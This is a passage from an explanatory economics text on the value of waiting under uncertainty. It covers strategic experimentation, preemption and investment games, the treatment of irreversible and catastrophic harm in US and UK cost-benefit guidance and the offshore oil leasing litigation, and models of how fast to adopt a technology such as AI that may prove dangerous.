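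If the governments cannot coordinate, each may run the trial with some probability. In equilibrium, running it and watching must be equally attractive. The chance that nobody runs the trial is then 18% with two governments and rises to 39% with ten, because each relies more on the others. Each government can expect only 3.3. If the ten agreed that one would run the trial and all would share the cost, each would get 4.83.

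Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, studied investors who each have some private information, which others can infer from whether they invest. Investors delay to watch each other, and the outcome is inefficient. Beyond a certain point, adding investors does not speed up investment or learning, and only increases the number who delay. If investors can respond to each other very quickly, investment may collapse because everyone reads the others' inaction as bad news.

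Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, give the example of health authorities testing a new drug that either works well or does nothing. Each success would prove to everyone that the drug works, while a long period without success makes everyone more pessimistic. If N authorities cooperate, they should keep testing until the probability that the drug works falls to

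p* = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

where s is the value of the old drug, g is the value of the new one if it works, and μ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which one authority would see successes with a working drug. Suppose a working new drug is worth twice as much as the old one, the discount rate is 5%, and one authority would see a success every ten years on average. An authority on its own should give up when the probability falls to 25%. Ten cooperating authorities should continue until it falls to about 4.5%, because a success would benefit all of them.

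When the ten act independently and all follow the same strategy, they stop at 25%, as each would alone. They do better by taking turns, and they learn faster the more evenly they share the burden. Keller and colleagues found that if the ten switch roles often enough, they can gather almost the right amount of information, but they still gather it too slowly.

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) describes a force that works against free-riding. In its model, results arrive gradually, so an encouraging result can persuade others to resume their own experiments. The first experimenter can then learn from those experiments, which is a reason to continue for longer. This does not happen in the drug example, because a single success leaves nothing more to learn.

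### Disasters that follow after a delay

A trial can also mislead if its harm takes time to appear. Suppose that a bad outcome in the valley has only a 30% chance of appearing during the trial. If the government sees nothing wrong, the probability of the good case rises only from 50% to 59%. The government would still flood the rest, because the average outcome is positive, but the trial would be worth about 2.3, compared with 3 for flooding everything immediately.

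In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) examine this problem for disasters that follow some time after an unknown threshold is crossed. They compare it to skating on thin ice. The first crack triggers the disaster, but the skater can still turn back until the ice breaks, and falling in close to the shore does less harm. The planner in their model cannot observe the trigger, unlike a skater who hears the crack. For example, warming may already have made the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet inevitable without anyone knowing.

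Their central quantity is the "legacy of the past", the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a disaster, given that none has happened yet. For a single step that had a probability F of crossing the threshold, the legacy after t years without a disaster is

F e^(−t/T) / (1 − F + F e^(−t/T))

where T is the average delay and e is about 2.718. If F is 20% and the average delay is 30 years, ten uneventful years reduce the legacy only to about 15%. If the average delay is one year, ten uneventful years reduce it almost to zero. The same safe record is much weaker evidence when disasters are slow to appear.

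A high legacy can justify more caution or less, depending on whether retreating would reduce the damage. If it would, the planner should retreat first. As time passes without a disaster, the legacy falls, and the planner can gradually resume and may eventually go further than before. In a pandemic, this could mean an early lockdown, after which the government lets infections rise again. A fast recent rise in infections justifies a stricter lockdown than a slow rise to the same level, because a collapse of the health system has had less time to appear.

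If retreat would do little to reduce the damage, a high legacy is a reason to experiment more. The disaster may already be on its way, so the planner might as well enjoy the benefits until it arrives. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. The result depends on their assumption that the planner cannot delay a disaster once it has been triggered. If retreat could also delay the disaster, the case for caution would be stronger.

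## How competition destroys the value of waiting

So far, the government in the valley example has had no rival for the site. Suppose instead that a rival may take the site during the wait, with probability k, leaving the government nothing. Flooding now is still worth 3, but waiting is worth 5(1 − k), so waiting is better only if k is below 40%. If the rival's arrival would only halve the value of waiting, the limit is 80%. If the good outcome were worth 100 instead of 10, the 40% limit would fall to 4%, because the government would have far more to lose by waiting.

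*Strategic investment under uncertainty* points out that a fixed probability does not explain why a rival enters when it does. The rival is also deciding whether to wait. Suppose two companies could each build the dam. If both try to build now, a coin toss decides who gets the site. If both wait, they both hear the news, and if it is good, a coin toss decides who builds. The table shows what one company can expect.

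| | Rival builds now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1.5 | 3 |
| Wait | 0 | 2.5 |

Building now is better for each company whatever its rival does, so both try to build. Each can expect 1.5, although each would get 2.5 if both waited. Together they get 3, the project's net present value, and lose the entire option value of 2. An exclusive licence would restore the option value, because its holder could wait without a rival building first. Each company here risks only its own money, whereas a disaster in an AI race would harm every competitor.

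### The preemption game

Preemption means acting early to stop a rival from acting first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, worked out how far preemption can go when two firms can act at any date. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, restates their model in formulas that are easy to apply to an example.

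Suppose two firms can each adopt a new technology that costs 200 today, and the cost falls by 5% a year. The interest rate is also 5%. A firm earns nothing without the technology, 10 a year while it is the only adopter, and 4 a year once both firms have adopted. The firm that adopts first is the leader and the other is the follower.

The follower compares another year's profit of 4 with what it would save by waiting. Waiting saves about 10% of the cost each year, half from the falling price and half from interest. The follower should therefore adopt when the cost falls to 40, after about 32 years. This plan has a present value of 8, regardless of when the leader adopted.

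The leader earns 10 a year until the follower adopts and 4 a year afterwards. If nobody could overtake it, the leader would wait until the cost of adopting had fallen to 100, when another year's delay would save 10 but lose 10 in earnings. All payoffs in the table are in today's money.

| Cost when the leader adopts | Years from now | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.1 | −6 | 8 |
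| 160 | 4.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 140 | 7.1 | 18 | 8 |
| 120 | 10.2 | 24 | 8 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 26 | 8 |

If one firm plans to adopt when the cost falls to 100, the other can expect only 8 as the follower. It would do better to adopt slightly earlier, at 101, and collect almost 26. The first firm would then prefer 102, and so on. The undercutting stops at 160, where leading and following are both worth 8, because following is better at any earlier date. In equilibrium, one firm adopts after four and a half years and the other waits until the cost is 40. Either firm is equally likely to go first.

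The threat of preemption has cost the leader 18 without benefiting the follower. But society as a whole may not lose, because customers get the technology about nine years sooner.

It may seem odd that a firm adopts at 160 when the leader's payoff is still rising. It does so because any hesitation would let the rival in. Suppose the cost somehow fell to 100 before anyone had adopted. If both firms then adopted at the same moment, each would lose 10. Let L, F and M be the payoffs from leading, following and adopting together. In each very short interval, each firm would adopt with probability

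α = (L − F) / (L − M) = (26 − 8) / (26 + 10) = ½

A firm that moved would have an even chance of getting 26 or losing 10, for an average of 8. This is no better than following, so a firm gains nothing by hesitating. Steg showed that Fudenberg and Tirole's unconventional treatment of these split-second decisions gives the right answer. If firms can act only on fixed dates, the symmetric equilibrium approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's as the dates get closer together.

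The result depends on the firms being able to react. The economist Jennifer Reinganum had earlier studied firms that commit to adoption dates in advance. With such commitments, one firm in the example could adopt at 100 and the other at 40, and the leader would keep its 26.

If moving first gains little, competing firms may both wait instead of trying to preempt each other. Suppose each firm already earns 4 a year from an older technology. A sole adopter of the new technology would earn 8 and reduce its rival's profit to 2, and each firm would earn 5 once both had adopted. If the firms race, the first adopts when the cost falls to 90, and each gets 66.5, less than the 80 their old business would be worth if the new technology had never been invented. They can instead wait until the cost falls to 10 and adopt together, which is worth 80.5 to each. Neither firm would deviate from this, because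 adopting first is worth at most 79.

Fudenberg and Tirole found that late, simultaneous adoption is an equilibrium whenever the gain from preemption is small enough. They also found that preemption equalises payoffs between two firms, but not necessarily among three or more.

Their model has no uncertainty, so waiting is valuable because the cost is falling, not because new information will arrive. According to Steg's *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024), many later models in which each firm makes one investment under uncertainty reach similar results.

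### More than two competitors

Most firms can expand in steps rather than making a single investment. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, modelled firms that sell the same product and can add capacity at any time, while demand moves at random. Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, restates the result. With n equal firms, each should invest when a new unit of capacity is worth this multiple of its cost:

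1 / (1 − 1/(nε))

With n firms, the required premium over cost is 1/(nε − 1), where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales would rise if the price fell by 1%. If ε is 1.5, a monopolist needs a premium of 200%, each of two firms needs 50%, and each of ten firms needs 7%.

The premium shrinks because new capacity lowers the price a firm gets for its existing output. A monopolist bears all that loss, whereas a firm with a tenth of the market bears a tenth of it and its competitors bear the rest.

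The last column of the next table gives the yearly revenue, per 100 of construction cost, at which firms build. It assumes an interest rate of 4%, a volatility of 20%, no expected growth in demand and no running costs.

| Number of firms | Required value of new capacity (cost = 1) | Revenue at which firms build |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 8.6 |
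| Very many | 1.00 | 8.0 |

Competition removes the profit from waiting, but uncertainty still delays investment. Even with very many firms, none builds at a revenue of 4, which would just cover the interest. Bad news can still lower the price, but competitors add capacity whenever it rises to a certain level, which keeps it from going higher. A new unit is therefore worth its cost only when revenue reaches 8. A firm that ignored future entry would then value the unit at twice its cost. The single investor in the earlier model, with the same interest rate and volatility, also waits until the value is twice the cost.

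Grenadier's firms also follow plans that they never revise in response to each other. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, showed that such plans are no longer an equilibrium once firms can react, because any firm could invest a little sooner and take its rivals' growth opportunities. They found an equilibrium in which the option to delay is worth nothing and every firm follows the ordinary net present value rule. Under that rule, even two firms in the table would build at a revenue of 8 instead of 12.

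Firms that can react to each other may still keep some of the value of waiting. In Steg's 2024 model, two firms keep some of it if the price at which they build depends on the larger firm's capacity. A firm that expands too far lowers the price at which both will build in future, which reduces its own later profits. This threat is credible, and neither firm has to remember which one expanded too far. How much of the value they keep depends on how aggressively each expects the other to invest. Novy-Marx likewise found several equilibria, in which investment matches that under perfect competition, Grenadier's formula or a shared monopoly, and did not claim to know which one real firms would choose.

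Grenadier's formula is therefore better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size. With only a few competitors, the value of waiting could be well below his figure.

### When rivals hold back

Competition can also cause delay. In the preemption game, the first firm to move operates for years without a competitor. If its rival can respond at once, moving first may only start a costly race.

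Suppose two companies can each spend 10 on research towards the same patent. If both do, each has an even chance of winning it. The patent is worth 30 on average if research starts now. If research starts next year, the patent will be worth either 44 or 4, with equal probability, and the companies will know which before spending anything.

A company with no rival should start now, which is worth 20, because waiting is worth only ½(44 − 10) = 17. With a rival, starting now is worth only 5 to each company, because the other would join immediately: an even chance of winning 30 is worth more than the 10 it costs. If both hold back, they race next year only if the patent is worth 44. Waiting is therefore worth ½(22 − 10) = 6 to each, so both wait.

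In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2002) modeled two firms competing for a patent whose value keeps changing, through research that may not succeed. Depending on the model's parameters, either one firm preempts the other or both hold back. When both hold back, they invest later than they would if they cooperated, because each fears starting a patent race. In a 1999 draft, Weeds reported that they can even wait longer than a firm with no competitor.

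This kind of delay depends on each company trusting the other to wait. In the example, a company that expects its rival to start now should start now too, and both then get 5 instead of 6.

Delay is more persistent when going second is an advantage. The follower may be able to copy the leader's design or learn from its mistakes, as when several governments wait for one of them to run a trial. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, found that this advantage leads to a war of attrition, in which each firm tries to outwait the other and entry comes too late.

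Suppose two firms are each waiting for the other to move. Going first is worth 3 at any time, going second is worth 5, and the interest rate is 5%. A firm that postpones going first loses 0.15 a year in interest. Waiting is worthwhile only if its rival has at least a 7.5% chance per year of moving first, which would gain the waiting firm 2. If both firms move at that rate, nobody moves for almost seven years on average. Each firm can expect only 3 in today's money, the same as if it had gone first immediately.

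### Evidence from Vancouver and the laboratory

*Irreversible investment, real options, and competition* (Bulan, Mayer and Somerville, 2009) tests whether competition weakens the effect of uncertainty on property developers, using data on 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. A one-standard-deviation increase in the volatility of returns reduced the probability of investment by 13%, about as much as a 9% fall in real prices would.

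Bulan and colleagues found that construction was delayed both by market-wide risk and by idiosyncratic risk, which is specific to a project. The effect of idiosyncratic risk is better evidence that uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, because investors can largely protect themselves from this risk by holding many different assets and so have little reason to demand a higher return for it.

Having more potential competitors near a project cancelled the effect of idiosyncratic risk. The theory predicts this if a developer who waits may lose buyers to a nearby project. However, the number of competitors near each site was not random, and developers may cluster where they would have built quickly anyway.

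Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who has rivals. In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) first tested people without rivals. Each participant watched the value of an investment change randomly and chose when to pay a fixed cost to invest. The opportunity could also expire without warning. According to a 2007 draft by Oprea and colleagues, 69 people played 80 rounds each.

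The researchers varied how far an investment's value had to rise above its cost before investing was the best choice. When this premium was low, participants invested close to the optimal threshold on average. When it was medium or high, they invested too early, though they waited for higher values when the optimal threshold was higher. By the last 20 rounds, they had moved closer to that threshold.

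Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010), in *Preemption Games*, then added rivals to the experiment by randomly matching 72 people into 600 groups of three. The first person in each group to invest received the value minus their cost, and the other two received nothing. Participants knew only their own cost, so each had to weigh a larger profit from waiting against the chance that someone with a lower cost would invest first.

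In the experiment, competition drastically lowered the value at which people invested, and the person with the lowest cost usually moved first, as the theory predicts. Impatience alone cannot explain the drop, because participants with rivals invested at lower values than those who faced the same kind of choice without rivals. But the experiment gave everything to the first investor, which makes the incentive to preempt as strong as it can be. Developers in Vancouver had a weaker incentive, since one who finished second still had a building to sell.

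## Irreversible and catastrophic harm in government cost-benefit analysis

Official guidance on cost-benefit analysis recognises that waiting can have value, but agencies seldom quantify it. American regulators have had instructions on the subject since 2003. In 2015, a court ruled that the US government did not have to calculate this value before scheduling sales of offshore drilling rights. Governments also have to decide how to treat harms so large that an ordinary average may be a poor guide.

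### Circular A-4

American federal agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of their most important regulations before issuing them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells them how in Circular A-4.

The 2003 version of OMB's Circular A-4 advises agencies to consider postponing a rule when a lack of data makes its effects uncertain. If time will reduce the uncertainty and some costs are irreversible, an agency can count the lost option to delay as a cost of acting now. Pindyck counts the same kind of cost in his example of a firm deciding whether to build a widget factory. The agency must also examine the harm to health, safety and the environment that delay would allow.

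The Circular's example of an irreversible cost is a sunk investment, so this passage mainly supports delaying regulation. It includes permanent damage that a rule would prevent, which Pindyck calls a sunk benefit, only as one of the burdens of delay.

In April 2023, OMB proposed revising Circular A-4, whose first version had been in use for 20 years (Hay and Xie, 2023, *Circular A-4*). The final text of November 2023 gave agencies more room to account for society's dislike of risk, whereas the 2003 version told them to generally assume risk neutrality. It also lowered the main discount rate to 2%, from the earlier rates of 3% and 7%. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the new Circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024. OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version.

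The change in discount rate greatly affects the present value of distant harm. Damage of $1 billion in 50 years counts as $372 million today at 2%, $228 million at 3% and $34 million at 7%. However, the 2003 Circular lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations.

### The offshore oil case

The main court ruling on the value of waiting is the D.C. Circuit's *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015). It concerned oil and gas leasing on the Outer Continental Shelf, the seabed beyond state waters. By law, the Interior Department draws up a schedule of lease sales there every five years. It then sells the leases and reviews the companies' plans, first for exploration and later for development. The 2012–2017 schedule listed 15 possible sales, 12 in the Gulf of Mexico and three off Alaska.

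The Center for Sustainable Economy (CSE), a non-profit organisation in Oregon, challenged the programme. It argued that the law required Interior to weigh the advantages of postponing leases and to quantify costs whenever it could. Economists know how to calculate the value of waiting, so CSE considered it irrational to leave that value out of the figures.

CSE's lawyer, Michael Livermore, had made the argument in a law review. Livermore (2013) wrote that officials often treat drilling as a now-or-never choice, and that as a result companies extract oil too early and do avoidable environmental damage.

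Suppose a barrel of oil will sell for $70 and cost $40 to extract. Drilling has a 25% chance of doing $60 of environmental damage per barrel and otherwise does none, so the average damage is $15. Leasing now is worth $70 − $40 − $15 = $15 a barrel, and the project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If five years of research would show whether drilling is harmful, the government could wait and lease only if it is harmless. Waiting would then be worth 75% of $30, or $22.50, which is about $19.40 in today's money at a 3% interest rate. That is more than the $15 from leasing now, so an analyst who used only the average damage would recommend leasing too soon.

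Interior's analysis included the environmental costs of not drilling. If companies left the offshore oil and gas in place, Americans would replace part of it with fuel from onshore wells and imports carried by tanker. Interior calculated that the resulting air pollution and spills near the coast would do at least as much harm as offshore drilling. CSE objected to how Interior divided these costs among regions, but the court found the method reasonable.

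Judge Cornelia Pillard, writing for two of the three judges, accepted that delaying drilling brings a "tangible present economic benefit", because drilling becomes cheaper and safer with time and people learn more about the damage that fossil fuels do. The drawback is that fuel people could use today stays in the ground.

But the court denied the petition. Interior had considered the value of waiting qualitatively, and had put off sales in the Chukchi and Beaufort Seas, off northern Alaska, until late in the programme to gather more information. CSE could not point to an established method for pricing this value in offshore leasing, and conceded that Interior had never tried to do so. A calculation would have required forecasts of drilling technology, ocean science and alternative energy, and estimates of harms that nobody yet knew about. The court cited Livermore's own article for the amount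 of data needed.

Pillard called the holding narrow. She wrote that an agency may not replace well-established quantitative methods with a verbal discussion whenever that is convenient, and that ignoring the method at issue might have been irrational if it had been in regular use. The third judge, David Sentelle, would have dismissed the case because he doubted that CSE had the right to sue, but he expressed no disagreement on the value of waiting. Livermore later wrote in The Conversation's *Offshore drilling* that the court had rejected the "now-or-never fallacy" even though it let the programme stand.

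The ruling gives agencies little reason to develop a method for the calculation. Interior could omit the calculation because no established method existed, and an agency that develops one makes its own future omissions harder to defend.

### Offshore leasing since the ruling

Interior now tests the timing of lease sales with a hurdle price, which resembles the investment threshold in McDonald and Siegel's model. If the expected price of oil or gas at the start of a programme is above the hurdle price, offering leases promptly is worth more than waiting five years. In the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *11th National Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas Leasing Draft Proposed Program* (2025), expected prices exceed the hurdle price in every proposed area with potential for development. Interior merged the bureau, which was its leasing agency, into a new Marine Minerals Administration in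 July 2026, according to the new agency's *MMA Drives Next Step in America’s Offshore Critical Mineral Strategy*.

The test is a step towards what CSE wanted, but it works through the market price. It can account for what people may learn about environmental damage only if the estimates behind the hurdle price do. It also isn't binding. The Secretary of the Interior may include an area that fails it, because the law lists other factors to balance. When BOEM revised its rules for judging whether companies' bids are high enough, it set aside comments about option value as out of scope.

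The 2025 draft proposes 34 sales, 21 of them off Alaska. The first would be in 2026 in the Beaufort Sea, one of the two areas where Interior had earlier postponed leasing to learn more. BOEM argues that including an area now keeps the choice open, since the Secretary can still remove it after further analysis. This is true at the planning stage, because a company cannot get a lease in an area that the final programme leaves out. Once the government sells a lease, though, the company holds much of the option over when to drill.

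BOEM also expects leasing to encourage exploration, which would improve knowledge of how much oil and gas there is. This is learning by acting, and some of the areas have not been explored for decades, or ever. This argument does not address CSE's point about environmental damage, which scientists can often study even if the government sells no leases.

The draft is the first of three proposals that the law requires before the Secretary can approve a programme. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Launches Expansive 11th National Offshore Leasing Program* (2025) announced an order to replace the existing 2024–2029 programme by October 2026. Courts have continued to give Interior wide discretion. In *Healthy Gulf* (2025), the D.C. Circuit expressed doubts about parts of the record on a later programme but upheld the programme.

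Congress has removed the government's option to delay many offshore oil lease sales. A 2025 law requires 36 sales by 2040, 30 in the Gulf and six in Cook Inlet, Alaska, regardless of the result of a hurdle price test. Oil companies can still choose not to bid. In August 2026, the government offered 81 million acres in the Gulf, and 12 companies bid on about 0.4% of them, according to MarineLink's *81m Acres Opened in Gulf of America Lease Sale* (2026), even though war had earlier sent oil prices to four-year highs.

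### Irreversible commitments in environmental impact statements

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies to report the irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources that a major project would involve. An agency must describe what it would permanently give up, but it does not have to calculate the value of keeping it or choose the more reversible plan.

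CSE also sued under NEPA, and the court held that this claim was premature. In a programme with several stages, the full NEPA duty arises only when Interior issues leases, because until then it has not irreversibly committed any resources. The judges thought a challenger would lose little by waiting, since nobody would drill in the meantime. But by the leasing stage, Interior has already settled the size, timing and location of sales across the country, and a challenger can contest only the sale at hand.

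When Congress amended NEPA in 2023, it kept the duty to disclose irreversible commitments of resources but narrowed it to federal resources. In 2025, the White House withdrew the government-wide regulations for carrying out the law, and the Supreme Court instructed judges to defer more to agencies' environmental reviews. According to BOEM's *11th National OCS Program Development*, Interior is preparing an environmental analysis under the leasing law for the new offshore programme, but the previous programme had a full impact statement under NEPA.

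### The Green Book and the OECD manual

British officials follow the Treasury's Green Book when they appraise spending and policies. The 2022 edition includes real options analysis as a way to handle uncertainty when a flexible design or a later decision could be valuable. An analyst draws a decision tree with branches for what the government may learn and what it could then do. Analysts don't do this routinely, and the standard appraisal compares the net present values of a short list of options and tests how sensitive the results are to the assumptions.

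The Green Book handles catastrophes mainly through the discount rate. The standard rate of 3.5% includes 1 percentage point for the risk that some disaster will wipe out a policy's returns or change them unpredictably. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through 50 years without such an event is about 61%, so benefits that far away count for less. This makes sense for a road or a hospital, but not for a policy meant to prevent the disaster, because that policy changes the risk itself.

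The OECD manual gives more specific guidance on waiting. The analyst should calculate the expected value of waiting, as in the valley example, and approve immediate development only if its expected value is higher. The manual treats the size of quasi-option value as less important than whether allowing for delay and learning changes the decision.

None of the three guides requires this calculation in ordinary cases, and analysts often discuss the issue in words instead, for the same practical reasons that they rarely estimate quasi-option value. Cost-benefit studies rarely include a forecast of what future research will find, so there are few examples to follow. Surveys can show that the public cares about keeping options open. In a study of a coastal wetland in Sardinia, described in the OECD manual, people who were told that scientists might learn more were willing to pay more for cautious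 plans. But such surveys measure preferences, not how likely the research is to succeed.

Analysts can often still make a rough calculation. In the oil example, an analyst who did not know the chance of severe damage could work out how high it must be to justify waiting. If the chance is p, leasing now is worth 30 − 60p and waiting is worth about 25.9(1 − p), so waiting is better when p is above about 12%. Officials could debate that figure more usefully than a general statement that more information might be valuable.

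### Sunstein's two principles

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed two principles to replace a general precautionary principle. One, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, holds that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should be willing to pay for the ability to prevent it later. In the valley example, this option costs the first period's income of 2 and provides protection worth 4.

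One objection is that every policy is irreversible in some respect. A pesticide ban may save a bird species, but farmers cannot recover the harvests they lose or any money they spend on new equipment. If neither option is reversible, a principle that favours the reversible one cannot be used to choose between them.

Sunstein accepts that both regulating and failing to regulate can cause irreversible losses, but argues that regulators can still compare these losses because they differ in degree. His 2008 article adds a second meaning of irreversibility, which covers losses different in kind from anything money can buy, such as the extinction of a species. This explains why many people see the loss of the bird as graver than the loss of the harvest, but it does not give regulators a way to calculate the difference. Some regulations also cause losses that money cannot replace, as when a ban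 delays a medicine that may have saved lives. The principle is therefore best read as a reason to include the value of flexibility in both the costs and the benefits of regulation.

The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special attention to the worst outcomes. Ordinary expected-value reasoning is enough to justify part of it. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, and Sunstein argues that people often neglect such risks because they seem remote. Politicians also have a reason to delay prevention when its costs are immediate but its benefits come long after they leave office.

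More controversially, Sunstein thinks that when nobody can assign probabilities, regulators may sometimes follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A government that applied maximin in the valley example would never flood the valley, even if the chance of a loss were tiny. Sunstein therefore limits the rule to cases where the worst outcome is far worse than the alternatives and avoiding it does not cost too much. Maximin also doesn't help if the precaution itself could lead to catastrophe.

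### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that extreme risks can overwhelm cost-benefit analysis even when probabilities are available. His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) contains what he called the dismal theorem, which holds that, under certain assumptions, the expected benefit of protecting a little future consumption is infinite.

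The theorem combines two assumptions. The poorer people are, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them. With constant relative risk aversion of γ, the value of an extra unit is proportional to

c^(−γ)

where c is consumption as a share of its normal level. If γ is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to a hundredth. The other assumption is that the probability of ever larger losses falls too slowly to offset this increase. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed.

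Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% and γ is 2. The table shows how much society should value one extra unit of guaranteed future consumption, where 1 is its value if no catastrophe is possible. In each row, the chance of a worse loss falls steadily as the loss grows. Each column assumes a different minimum share of normal consumption that could remain.

| Chance of losing at least 99% | At least 1% remains | At least 0.01% remains | At least 0.0001% remains |
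|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 201 | 20,001 |

In the top row, the worst outcomes are so unlikely that the analyst can ignore the exact limit on losses. In the bottom row, the limit determines the answer, which grows without bound as the limit approaches zero. Weitzman showed that a fat tail arises when scientists estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, because they cannot rule out that the true spread is much wider than it looks. In his model, the probabilities eventually fall even more slowly than in the bottom row.

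Weitzman recognised that there must be some limit on what society should spend to prevent climate change, such as one set by a finite value for the survival of humanity. He argued that the result then depends heavily on this limit and on the shape of the tail, about which there is hardly any evidence. An analyst who leaves out the extreme outcomes also makes an assumption about them, which may matter more than the choice of discount rate.

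William Nordhaus, who created the DICE climate model, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Few people behave as if it does, since they would then give up almost all their income to remove a minute chance of an asteroid strike. If that value has an upper limit, or the tail of the probability distribution is thinner, the expected benefit is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again.

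Nordhaus also tested extreme assumptions in his climate model. The economy collapsed only when the climate was very sensitive to carbon dioxide, damage rose very steeply with temperature, and governments did nothing as the evidence came in. People would normally learn that the situation was getting worse and change course.

Nordhaus's reply assumes that late action would still work or, in the terms of the precaution example, that h, the chance of being too late, is small. Weitzman answered that carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long, and the climate responds so slowly, that a correction might come too late. Nordhaus argues persuasively that an infinite expected benefit is a product of the mathematics and not a guide to spending. But a finite answer can still depend heavily on the assumed limit on losses, as the bottom row of the table shows, so analysts should report results for several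 limits.

### Planned review

A government that must act before it knows much can make its rule easier to change. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), published by George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, recommends this as the default for new technologies, because regulators start with little information about them and the technologies keep changing. The paper proposes scheduling reviews in advance and updating the rule as evidence arrives.

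The benefit can be large enough to change the decision. In the precaution example, acting now costs 3 and waiting for news costs 2.5 on average, so the government should wait. Suppose that 1 of the 3 pays for equipment and the other 2 are running costs that fall due after the news arrives. If a review can end the rule when the threat turns out not to be real, companies save the 2 half the time. Acting now then costs 2 on average, which is less than the 2.5 for waiting, so the government should act.

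London's flood defences are an example of preserving option value in physical investments. Under the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, the Environment Agency maintains and raises the existing defences while it monitors sea levels, and postpones the decision on a possible new barrier.

Planned review also has drawbacks. A company that expects the rules to change may postpone investments, as the threshold model predicts when uncertainty rises. Some opponents of early AI laws make a similar case for waiting. Companies may also find ways around a rule or campaign against it. *Adaptive Regulation* therefore advises regulators to prepare to cope with harm as well as try to prevent it.

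Repealing a rule after a review cannot bring back an extinct species or undo a disaster that happened before the review was due. For extreme risks, the paper recommends that regulators specify possible disasters in advance and use scenarios to plan for them, because if they wait for evidence of the worst outcome, they may get it only after the damage is done.

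## How fast to adopt a technology that may prove dangerous

A technology such as AI spreads through an economy over years, unlike a dam, which is a single project. A government can try to control how fast the technology spreads, and may learn as it does whether it is dangerous. Economists who have modelled this choice disagree about whether the prospect of learning is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly or more quickly. Their answers depend mainly on whether evidence of harm arrives with time or only through use.

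### Slow adoption that later accelerates

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, the sectors that have switched suffer damage, and some cannot switch back. For example, secondary schools that have adopted language models may be unable to remove them, even if the models harm learning.

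Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has the same chance of arriving each year, so every year without one makes it less likely that one is coming at all. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn this simply by waiting, at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology.

Let O and N be a sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology. In their main example, a sector should switch when

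N − O > μλη [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left-hand side is the extra output from switching this year. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector will then be stuck with the new technology. The brackets contain what a stuck sector loses from then on, which is the old technology's output plus damage of δ times the new technology's output, minus the new technology's output. The discount rate is ρ, and gₒ and gₙ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

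Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4% and assume that the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. They put the initial probability of a disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also count lesser misuses. They assume that a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, that half the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it, and that the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The table applies their formula to these figures.

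| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years in the first case and almost 60 in the second. The sectors with the least to lose switch first. Adoption then accelerates because expected damage is proportional to the remaining probability of a disaster. A fall in that probability from 20% to 18% cuts expected damage by a tenth, but a fall from 4% to 2% halves it.

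In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage if people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of them.

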